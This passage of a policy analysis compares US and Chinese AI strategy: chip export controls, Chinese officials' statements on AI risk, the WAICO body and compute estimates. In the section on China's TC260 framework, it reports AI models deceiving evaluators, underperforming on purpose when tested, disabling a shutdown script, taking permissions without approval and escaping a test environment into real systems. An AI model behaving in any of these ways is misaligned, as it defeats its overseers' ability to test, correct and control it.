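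The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance in AI". Its premise is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. The plan contains little about China itself. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, count two mentions of the country, neither of which concerns Beijing's political goals. Both writers are hawks and consider this a serious omission.

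Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is an anecdote, but it is what Jervis's spiral model would predict.

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, whom Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) calls key architects of Trump's AI agenda, wanted to win by spreading the American "technology stack", meaning the chips, models and software used to deliver AI. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Krishnan wanted as much as possible of the world's AI output to come from American models on American hardware. Axios described his aim as market share in *White House AI adviser targets market share in race with China* (September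 2025). This aim rested on a belief that China was a rival exporter, ready to supply any market that American companies left.

Sullivan shared part of this view. He told Axios that Marc Andreessen had urged him to consider the advantages of the world's AI running on "American rails", and that he thought this was a fair point. By mid-2025 he too wanted the world to use American chips, including in the Gulf states, but with security conditions and a limit on the number of chips. The two administrations differed much more over whether China should be a customer.

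### The chip reversals of 2025

In May 2025, the Commerce Department rescinded the Diffusion rule two days before it was due to take effect, saying the rule "would have stifled American innovation". In April, the administration had blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

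In December, Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". According to Brookings, the terms included a 25 percent payment to the government, checks on buyers and a cap on sales at half the volume sold to American customers.

Sacks defended such sales on strategic grounds, arguing that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. This assumes that Beijing would let its companies remain dependent on American suppliers. But when China's government approved some H200 imports, it attached conditions meant to keep the country moving towards self-reliance. Chinese companies could use American chips to build better models in the meantime and still switch to domestic chips later.

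Trump might have approved the sales to please Nvidia or protect a trade truce, whatever he believed about Chinese AI, so they are weaker evidence of the administration's view of China than they seem. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bypassed the bureaucracy to strike deals directly with the president, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). China had also threatened to withhold rare earths, and Sullivan thinks the threat made Washington timid.

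Trump's officials also disagreed among themselves. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access to them without a licence. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about the same labs. According to Phenomenal World (2025), security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration protested against the H20 sales as "a strategic misstep".

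The National Security Strategy of November 2025 put the economic relationship with China first. Dodge and Hochberg contrast it with the strategy from Trump's first term, which treated China as a leading power trying to overturn the existing order. Sullivan, a Democrat, agrees that China had become a lower priority. He attributes this to Trump's wish for a deal and respect for strong leaders. This is a political opponent's guess at Trump's motives, though the chip sales are consistent with the wish for a deal.

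### How beliefs about superintelligence changed the policy

Officials in both administrations thought that China wanted to overtake the United States. Their advice on chips differed partly because they disagreed about how soon advanced AI might arrive. Sullivan thought that transformative AI might arrive within a couple of years and that whoever controlled it could gain a large military advantage, so he wanted to keep computing power away from China. According to Transformer, Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as a harmful distraction that had already turned out to be wrong. If AGI is not close, chips look more like an ordinary product, and refusing to sell them to China gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market.

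Sullivan has since acknowledged that the right chip policy depends largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau, according to Brookings' summary of an article he wrote with Tal Feldman in January 2026. If superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, and China is racing at full speed, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. This conclusion rests on one belief about China and two about technology, and a change in any of them could weaken it.

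The Brookings commentary accepts the framework but defends Trump's looser controls, arguing that progress had stalled. That claim was doubtful in February 2026 and is now out of date. By September, as Amodei's essay described, AI had begun to speed up its own development. By Brookings' reasoning, the case for loosening the controls has weakened, even if nothing has changed in Beijing.

Governments that expect AGI soon can choose different policies. Biden's officials took the possibility seriously and sought both a larger lead over China and talks with it about shared risks. A government that expected AGI soon and also thought nobody could control it might put an agreement first.

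The table separates what officials stated about China from what readers can infer from the policies. The inferences are less certain.

| Document or decision | Stated about China or rivals | Inferred from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | Seeks AI leadership by 2030 and uses advanced computing for weapons and surveillance | Computing power drives progress in AI |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | Seeks to surpass American military power | Chinese companies will exploit any gap in the rules |
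| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Very little | America can regulate AI and still lead |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Competitors treat AI as a top priority | A lead in research is wasted if the government adopts AI slowly |
| AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Could get chips for its military through third countries | AGI may be only years away |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Nothing | Biden's safety rules put the American lead at risk |
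| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Authoritarian regimes steal and misuse AI | Overregulation is a more urgent danger than AI itself |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Little, though the plan is framed as a race | China will supply the markets America neglects |
| H20 and H200 sales, July to December 2025 | Better that its AI runs on American chips (Sacks) | AGI is not imminent, or a trade deal matters more |
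| National Security Strategy, November 2025 | Mainly an economic challenge | Beijing is a government to make deals with |

### What the public documents leave out

Official documents are an imperfect guide to what officials believe. The Commerce Department has to justify export controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and military uses of chips are the easiest justification. An official who was privately more worried about AGI would still have had good reason to write about military uses. The 2022 rule doesn't mention superintelligence, but that is weak evidence that nobody involved was thinking about it. Similarly, Trump's officials may have avoided naming China because the president wanted good relations with Xi.

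Some of the most relevant material is secret. The 2024 memorandum has a classified annex on adversaries' use of AI, among other subjects. The public threat assessment gives the intelligence agencies' conclusions about China's military goals but little of the evidence for them. Later interviews with former officials fill some gaps, but those officials are also defending their own decisions. Sullivan told Labenz that he could not say much about the Chinese malware he had dealt with.

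The documents contain almost nothing on whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI or whether they would keep an agreement to limit it. The White House may have had detailed private assessments of both questions, or none, and any it had may have conflicted. McGuire and Sullivan served in the same White House, but McGuire left government expecting Beijing to break any meaningful limits it accepted, while Sullivan was urging Trump to seek further agreements with Xi.

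## What Chinese leaders and state bodies say about AI risk

Chinese leaders have said for years that AI must stay "controllable", and since 2025 they have become more specific about what could go wrong. In July 2026, Xi Jinping spoke publicly about preventing loss of control. In September, a standards committee guided by China's internet regulator described AI models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down. This is good evidence that parts of the Chinese state are concerned about AI, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to limits. Officials call for "governance", but in their main statements they don't accept a cap on AI's capabilities or offer to let foreign inspectors into a Chinese lab.

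### From the 2017 plan to the 2025 Action Plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued an AI plan to ministries and provincial governments in 2017. The plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030 and told them to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used the same phrase in October 2018 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior officials. His main message was that China must seize the high ground in core AI technology and keep that technology in its own hands. He was instructing the people who run the country, so this is strong evidence that he wanted China to lead in AI, but it does not show that he wanted superintelligence.

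"Controllable" can refer to something other than rogue AI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments from a Stanford project, that "control" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

Chinese diplomats used more vivid language when speaking to foreigners. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his speech and many later ones.

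Three months after Zhang's speech, Xi launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Foreign Ministry published to state China's position to other governments. It called on developers to keep AI under human control and supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. It also said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and, a year after the first American chip controls, opposed the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to hold other countries back.

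Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to describing an AI race as a danger in itself. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* identifies him as one of China's top seven officials. At Davos on 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, he warned business leaders and foreign officials that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious threat that people ignore. He said China was ready to discuss "robust rules" under the UN, but did not say what the rules would restrict. A government that saw AI as an assurance game might well talk like this, but so might one that was behind and wanted the leading country to slow down.

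Premier Li Qiang, who ranks second in the Party, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, he acknowledged the risks of AI, said humanity should always control it, and wanted a global governance framework as soon as possible. The conference also released an Action Plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It begins by calling AI an "international public good" that brings unprecedented opportunities for development. The plan renewed the call for a "widely recognized safety governance framework" but did not commit China to slow anything down.

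### Xi's Shanghai speech

Xi attended the Shanghai conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026, when he gave the keynote to foreign officials, companies and researchers. In the published text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

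Arcesati knows of no earlier time when Xi mentioned loss of control over AI in particular. At a Politburo study session in January, he had raised loss of control over future technologies in general. She also noted that he distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves as well as misuse. She still doubts that China's leaders share the concerns of AI safety researchers abroad. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's main theory journal described human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI.

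Xi's speech was at least as much about growth as about risk. He promoted open-source AI as a "rare, historic opportunity" and said China wanted its "fine steed of AI" to gallop with both speed and stability. His horse metaphor was more optimistic than Zhang's, and he gave no hint that AI development should slow down.

In the same DigiChina collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes China's new emphasis on safety to its technical progress. While Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that those models are near the frontier, Beijing has more reason to address it and to reassure foreign customers. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". If she is right that concern grows as Chinese models improve, McGuire's plan to widen the American lead could make Beijing less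 worried about its own AI, though perhaps more worried about America's. But her explanation is hard to separate from the possible effect of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had alarmed governments in the spring. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that the model may have raised the importance of AI safety in US–China relations.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi again said that AI should stay "under human control", as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. In November he called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

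### What the technical framework adds

The most detailed official description of AI risk comes from a much less powerful body, TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. It published versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, 2025 and 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and treat the second version as a guide to how technical experts and policy advisers think. The law firm Haynes Boone described the first version as non-binding.

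China Media Project (2024) noted that TC260's first version had already considered AI that tries to seize control from humans. It presented this as an extreme scenario in which AI became self-aware. The second version added a principle on preventing loss of control. A researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that one purpose was to protect humanity's long-term survival, China Daily reported.

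By the third version of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 was describing things that models had reportedly done. The preface says that AI already shows signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems make AI better. It calls for vigilance in case the technology develops at a speed or in a direction that people cannot foresee or control. TC260's list of safety risks from models themselves includes taking system permissions and outside resources without approval, deceiving evaluators, hiding real capabilities and refusing instructions. The framework cites industry reports of a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task, and of others that performed worse on purpose once they noticed they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores, which closely resembles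 what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

Western researchers who study loss of control worry about these same behaviours. But TC260 lists them among dozens of other risks, including biased training data and emotional dependence on robots. In its statement of principles, TC260 calls AI innovation and development the "first priority", and preventing risks the starting point and goal of its governance work. In the same section, it proposes research into shared norms for catastrophic risks.

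The framework also shows that Xi's speech influenced the bureaucracy. TC260 repeats whole phrases from the speech, including the list of legal, monitoring, warning and emergency systems, and says it is looking for answers to the four questions he posed in Shanghai. This suggests that Chinese officials took the speech as guidance for their own work as well as a message to foreigners, though it does not prove that any lab changed its behaviour.

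Other state-linked experts rank the danger lower. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged around the end of 2025 that people might lose control of AGI, but rated this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. In May 2026, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that the government had put AI safety up for discussion but that "they haven't made up their mind on what they think of it". The speech and the third framework came later and may mean that officials' views have changed since, though a standards committee cannot decide the leadership's position.

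### What the texts accept, and what they ask for in return

| Text | Speaker and audience | Concern | Position on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, July 2017 | State Council, to ministries and provinces | AI should be "controllable" | None; aims for world leadership by 2030 |
| Xi, October 2018 | Party leader, to the Politburo | The same phrase | None; wants the high ground in core technology |
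| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Xi and the Foreign Ministry, to other governments | AI should stay under human control | Supports UN talks on an international institution |
| Ding, January 2025 | Vice premier, to Davos | Reckless competition between countries | Ready to discuss "robust rules" |
| Li and the Action Plan, July 2025 | Premier, to an international conference | Humanity should always control AI | Wants a global framework soon |
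| Xi, July 2026 | Party leader, to the same conference | Loss of control | Wants a framework based on consensus |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Standards committee, to developers and officials | Self-improvement, deception, refusal to shut down | Safeguards matched to risk; no ceiling in its principles |

Among these texts, a principle in the third framework comes closest to a limit on capability. TC260 wants to grade risks partly by how intelligent a system is and to match safeguards to the grade. A government could use these grades to set a threshold for dangerous models, but the principle itself does not forbid any model. Zhang's "stop button" would not limit capability either. A way to switch off a system that misbehaves would be useful under a treaty, but a country could install one in every model and still race.

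Inspection gets even less support. TC260 complains that closed models are hard for outsiders to audit, a criticism that applies more to most leading American models than to China's open ones. It does not offer to open Chinese data centres to inspectors.

China has not publicly offered a cap or inspections, which undercuts the claim that it has agreed in principle to a treaty. But Beijing might still bargain over limits if the terms were good. Governments rarely reveal a negotiating position in a keynote speech, and Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a cap or inspections either.

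Those terms would probably reflect four demands that Chinese officials make repeatedly: equal rights to develop AI, a central role for the UN, support for open-source models, and an end to what Xi calls "overstretching the national security concept". He made the last demand immediately after calling for human control over AI. In the third framework, TC260 likewise lists export controls as a safety risk, because foreign governments could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Its wording closely follows the 2023 diplomatic text.

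The demand for equal rights would conflict with any cap that froze Chinese AI below the American level, as Salib predicted, but it would not rule out the same cap for both countries. The demand for a UN role looks more flexible. Four days after Xi's visit to Washington, the Foreign Ministry called talks with the United States an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, but still asked for the UN to have the central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

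Open source may be the hardest demand to fit into a restraint agreement, since no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. TC260 warns that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot repair every copy. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China told DigiChina that, despite such concerns, Xi was not ready to abandon open source, because cheap Chinese models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. But she expected more testing before release and stricter rules about what companies could publish.

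### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, China proposed a new international body for AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Xi repeated the proposal that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, where he said the body would promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A year after the first proposal, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) was established in Shanghai.

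Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding document, including Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, but no major Western democracy joined. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, adds that the organisation is based in Shanghai and draws its staff from Chinese ministries. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". In the same speech, he promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather.

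Schaefer sees WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, but thinks this offer is more attractive than most. Her account is compatible with Xi's, because a country can gain influence by sharing technology generously.

WAICO's membership limits what it could contribute to an AI restraint agreement. It cannot constrain frontier AI in the United States, which is not a member, and most signatories have no frontier labs to restrain. It could still spread safety standards among its members, and TC260 names it as a platform for cooperation on AI safety. Founding WAICO shows that Beijing is willing to spend money and diplomatic effort on AI governance that it can lead, but provides little evidence about whether Beijing would accept rules that others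 help enforce.

### At home and abroad

Chinese officials warn about loss of control at home as well as when speaking to foreigners, which gives less reason to suspect that the warnings are a performance. Xi raised the issue in general terms in a closed Politburo session, and TC260 wrote its framework partly for Chinese developers.

The emphasis changes with the audience, though. In September 2026, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on AI risk in a Chinese cybersecurity magazine. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) summarises his six categories of risk, which begin with political security. Chen warned that hostile forces could use fake audio, video and accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, tighter management of data and online information, better monitoring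 of risks and more domestic technology, but he did not propose slowing AI down.

Lee, who works at an American think tank focused on competition with China, concludes that the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed, while the American one is about safety versus speed. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the two sides can easily misunderstand each other. When Xi calls for human control of AI, Lee asks whose control he means. That is a fair question, but Xi could mean both the Party's control and human control in general, because a Party that wants to decide what its citizens read would also have reason to fear a machine that nobody can switch off.

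Lee also finds little sign of support for restraint in the published doctrine of China's armed forces. Experts who worry about frontier risks seem to have much less power than the security and industrial ministries. This bears more on whether China would consent to an agreement than on whether it is concerned about AI risk, because the institutions that would have to give something up are not the ones writing about deceptive models.

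Two events on 14 September 2026 show how misleading a single quotation can be. Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry seemed to dismiss American alarm about AI with his remark about "fear-mongering", but the same sentence also condemned "confrontation and vicious competition". On the same day, another state body, TC260, published its own warnings about AI. It released its third framework at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, as Xinhua announced in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

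The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo spoke after Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Guo was asked about Amodei's September essay, which warned about both AI itself and a Chinese lead. So "fear-mongering" could refer to fear of AI or fear of China. Guo's remark is evidence that Beijing disliked the essay, but not that Beijing thinks AI is safe.

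### How Chinese analysts read American motives

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy whose writer has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, reports that many Chinese policy analysts find it hard to trust American safety proposals while Washington treats AI as a zero-sum contest and keeps tightening its chip controls. They think the proposals may be meant to constrain China's rise. Some see an older pattern, in which the United States seeks negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. People who believe this would distrust an American offer at any point in the race, including when the American advantage is greatest, which is when McGuire hopes to make one.

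Other analysts ask why the United States should lead the conversation. China has AI rules that involve several agencies, while the United States has no general federal AI law. These analysts argue that if Americans were truly frightened, they would start by restraining their own companies.

Some Chinese experts also worry that joint testing could let American intelligence collect information about leading Chinese companies and sensitive data. Geopolitechs expects them to consider "white-box" inspection, which gives inspectors access to a model's inner workings, unacceptable. But without that access, promises might be impossible to enforce. If the government shares these experts' view, that is a more serious obstacle to a treaty than anything in Xi's speech.

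Chinese observers also doubt that American promises would last, because Congress or the next president could abandon them. They worry that China might make real concessions and still be accused of breaking the deal. Americans who expect China to cheat rarely consider that China would also need assurance that the United States would comply.

Five researchers at Fudan University express similar suspicions about Anthropic in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). They point out that the company called for a coordinated pause three days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. They also cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They add that Anthropic's two "red lines" for military customers mainly protect Americans and leave foreign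 intelligence work largely unrestricted.

The researchers do not think a pause would be easy to verify, even if everyone were sincere. Labs can train models secretly in private data centres, and leading American companies are moving more of their work onto classified military networks. "No state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," they write, which is almost exactly what American sceptics say about China.

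The containment argument is useful to Beijing because it lets officials refuse a proposal and blame the other side. But the suspicion is probably also real. The Fudan article first appeared on the Chinese social network WeChat, for Chinese readers, and much of the evidence for it comes from Washington's own statements. Not everyone shares this suspicion. In May 2026, another commentary from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation with the United States on AI promising.

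### MIRI's list of promising signals

MIRI's memo, last updated in October 2026, has thirteen entries. Eight quote or describe officials, state bodies and international agreements, and the other five cover scholars and an AI safety institute. The memo is useful evidence that Chinese officials do talk about losing control of AI. An ambassador, a standards committee and Xi himself have all done so, over three years and to different audiences.

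MIRI set out to collect encouraging statements, so the memo cannot show how typical they are. Its longest quotation from Xi stops just before he objects to stretching the concept of national security. The entry on TC260 leaves out the description of development as the "first priority" and the complaint about export controls, and the October update omits Guo's "fear-mongering" remark from the previous month. The memo begins by saying that China has signalled a willingness to engage on governance since 2017. It cites the State Council's plan for this but does not mention the plan's most famous goal, world leadership in AI.

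MIRI has corrected one exaggeration. The July version said Xi had warned in Shanghai that AI "could escape human control". By October, MIRI had removed that phrase and kept only his call for measures to prevent loss of control.

Even a balanced list would consist mostly of statements that commit the speaker to little. Calling for a UN framework, for example, requires almost no sacrifice from Beijing and pleases governments that dislike American dominance. Statements that cut against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. TC260 made one when it admitted that nobody can fully repair an open model after release, since Xi had been promoting open source two months earlier. That admission supports the view that Chinese experts take the risks seriously, but not that Beijing would consent to an agreement. An offer to hold back a Chinese model if an American company held back a comparable one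 would be evidence of consent, because it would require a concession, but MIRI's memo contains nothing like that.

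## What China's spending, chips and domestic rules show

Racing for superintelligence takes a lot of money and chips, and requiring companies to submit models for review slows them down. China's use of money, chips and law is therefore better evidence of its aims and concerns than its leaders' speeches. So far, this evidence suggests the government wants to spread AI throughout the economy and stop depending on American chips. There is no public evidence of a state project to build superintelligence, though some Chinese companies hope to build it.

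### The case that China is not racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, made this case in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. He argues that the idea of two countries racing for global dominance comes almost entirely from the West, and that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies. In The Wire China the same year, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent.

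Official plans mostly support them. The State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025 calls for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but does not mention AGI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", in Transformer's translation. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI", so it need not refer to AI that matches people at everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party has long asked "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals" over the next five years.

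Chinese companies are spending heavily on AI, but far less than American ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for 2026 at $650 billion. The research firm Rhodium Group surveyed 13 listed Chinese firms and expects their spending on AI infrastructure to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Rhodium estimates that China's whole build-out is 15 to 20 percent of the American level. The gap is wider in private investment, which Stanford's AI Index found to be 23 times as large in the United States, according to The Next Web (2026). That comparison leaves out state funds, which matter more in China.

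China's spending on AI is useful evidence of its intentions because Washington can't restrict it the way it restricts China's supply of chips. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". If Xi believed that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the world, he could presumably have had China's state banks cover DeepSeek's costs. State banks do lend to the industry, but the trillion yuan of support for AI that the Bank of China announced in January 2025 was spread over five years and the whole supply chain.

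### The case that it is

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist has called the idea of AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, though Wu's statement is an exception. The lack of a state programme is only partly reassuring, because the American race also began with companies rather than the government. If the danger is losing control of AI, a private lab could cause it without help from Beijing.

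The strongest evidence of a race is the effort that Chinese buyers have put into getting chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 "H100-equivalents" into China by the end of 2025, meaning as much computing power as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That would be about a third of all the AI compute in the country. It would also exceed the 460,000 or so that China bought legally from foreign suppliers, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

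Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. It also estimated how many sellers were active in China's grey market and how much each sold. The two results overlap, but the true total could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Trade records offer a rough check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

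Chinese companies also rent restricted chips in foreign data centres, which was generally legal until November 2026. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. His main example is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented many of them to Chinese customers. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

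The Chinese state seems to be involved in chip smuggling, though smugglers have their own motive because selling these chips is legal inside China and very profitable. An opinion piece, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), cites a New York Times report that China's main intelligence service has made getting around controls on AI technology a national priority. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and other sources to identify universities as one route for restricted chips. If these reports are right, Beijing badly wants more compute. They don't show what it wants the compute for, since putting AI in every factory and hospital would also take a lot.

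Distillation of American models is similarly ambiguous evidence of China's intentions. Chan thinks it explains only part of the Chinese labs' success, because their technical reports describe real innovations that American AI leaders have recognised. A lab that copies can stay close behind the leader cheaply but will find it hard to overtake. But copying could also be the first stage of an attempt to win.

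Military use does not settle the question either. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu as companies tied to the Chinese military, but an army could want their help even with AI that is no more capable than today's.

### How close the models are

Estimates of China's AI lag in late 2026 range from about three to nine months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best American models on public release. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase the lag to as much as nine months. These comparisons can understate the American lead because labs sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did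 with Mythos Preview.

On some measures, the difference between the best American and Chinese models is barely noticeable. In March 2026, the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. A lead of that size means voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

Chinese labs have kept this close with far less compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, estimates that the United States has about six times as much compute installed as Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. It projects that strict enforcement of American export controls would raise the ratio to 12 in 2027, and that by 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17, depending on how fast China expands its own chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*,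 expect Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to improve substantially by 2030, but think export controls make it unlikely to catch up with Nvidia.

The small gap shows that Chinese companies are trying hard to build frontier models. It is weak evidence about the government's aim, but it makes misjudging that aim more dangerous. A country three months behind could join a race soon after deciding to, giving its rival much less warning than a country five years behind would.

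### Why a shortage of chips hides the aim

If Beijing wanted superintelligence but could not get enough chips, its labs would work on efficiency, its planners would promote useful applications, and it would avoid announcing a goal it could not reach. A government with no interest in superintelligence would do much the same. Chan attributes China's approach to both necessity and policy, and the available evidence does not show how much each contributes.

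Such evidence may say little about whether Beijing wants to race. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing does not want to race. The analyst also thinks that a government with no wish to race would have a 90 percent chance of behaving as China has, and that one that wanted to race but lacked chips would have a 70 percent chance. China's behaviour should then raise the analyst's estimate that Beijing does not want to race to only 56 percent.

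The AI+ plan is especially weak evidence, because a country can spread AI through its economy while also pursuing frontier AI. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argues that China is already doing both. It is also unclear whether China chose to concentrate on adoption because it is better at adoption than the United States. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other.

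Two facts about China's behaviour are harder to explain by a shortage of chips. The first is that China has not pooled its compute. A shortage makes pooling more attractive, because a country with few chips can match its rival's largest training runs only by putting many of them in one place. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly three times as much as xAI, then one of the leading American labs. That was nominally enough for a serious national project, although pooling the chips would have been difficult because they were of many types, belonged to many owners, and included H20s, which suit running models better than training them. Still, a government in a hurry would probably have tried.

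Beijing also restricted imports of the H20 chip once Washington allowed sales again, and later limited imports of the H200 to protect its own chipmakers. American regulators have since approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had arrived by November 2026. Slow deliveries may explain part of the difference. But if Beijing had expected the next two years to decide the future of the world, it would surely have taken every chip it could get.

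If a government that did not want to race would refuse chips 60 percent of the time, and a racing government only 20 percent, then China's refusal alone would raise the analyst's estimate that it does not want to race from 50 percent to 75 percent. But the refusal is mainly evidence against a short race. A government preparing for a race lasting ten or fifteen years might well accept weaker models now to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off.

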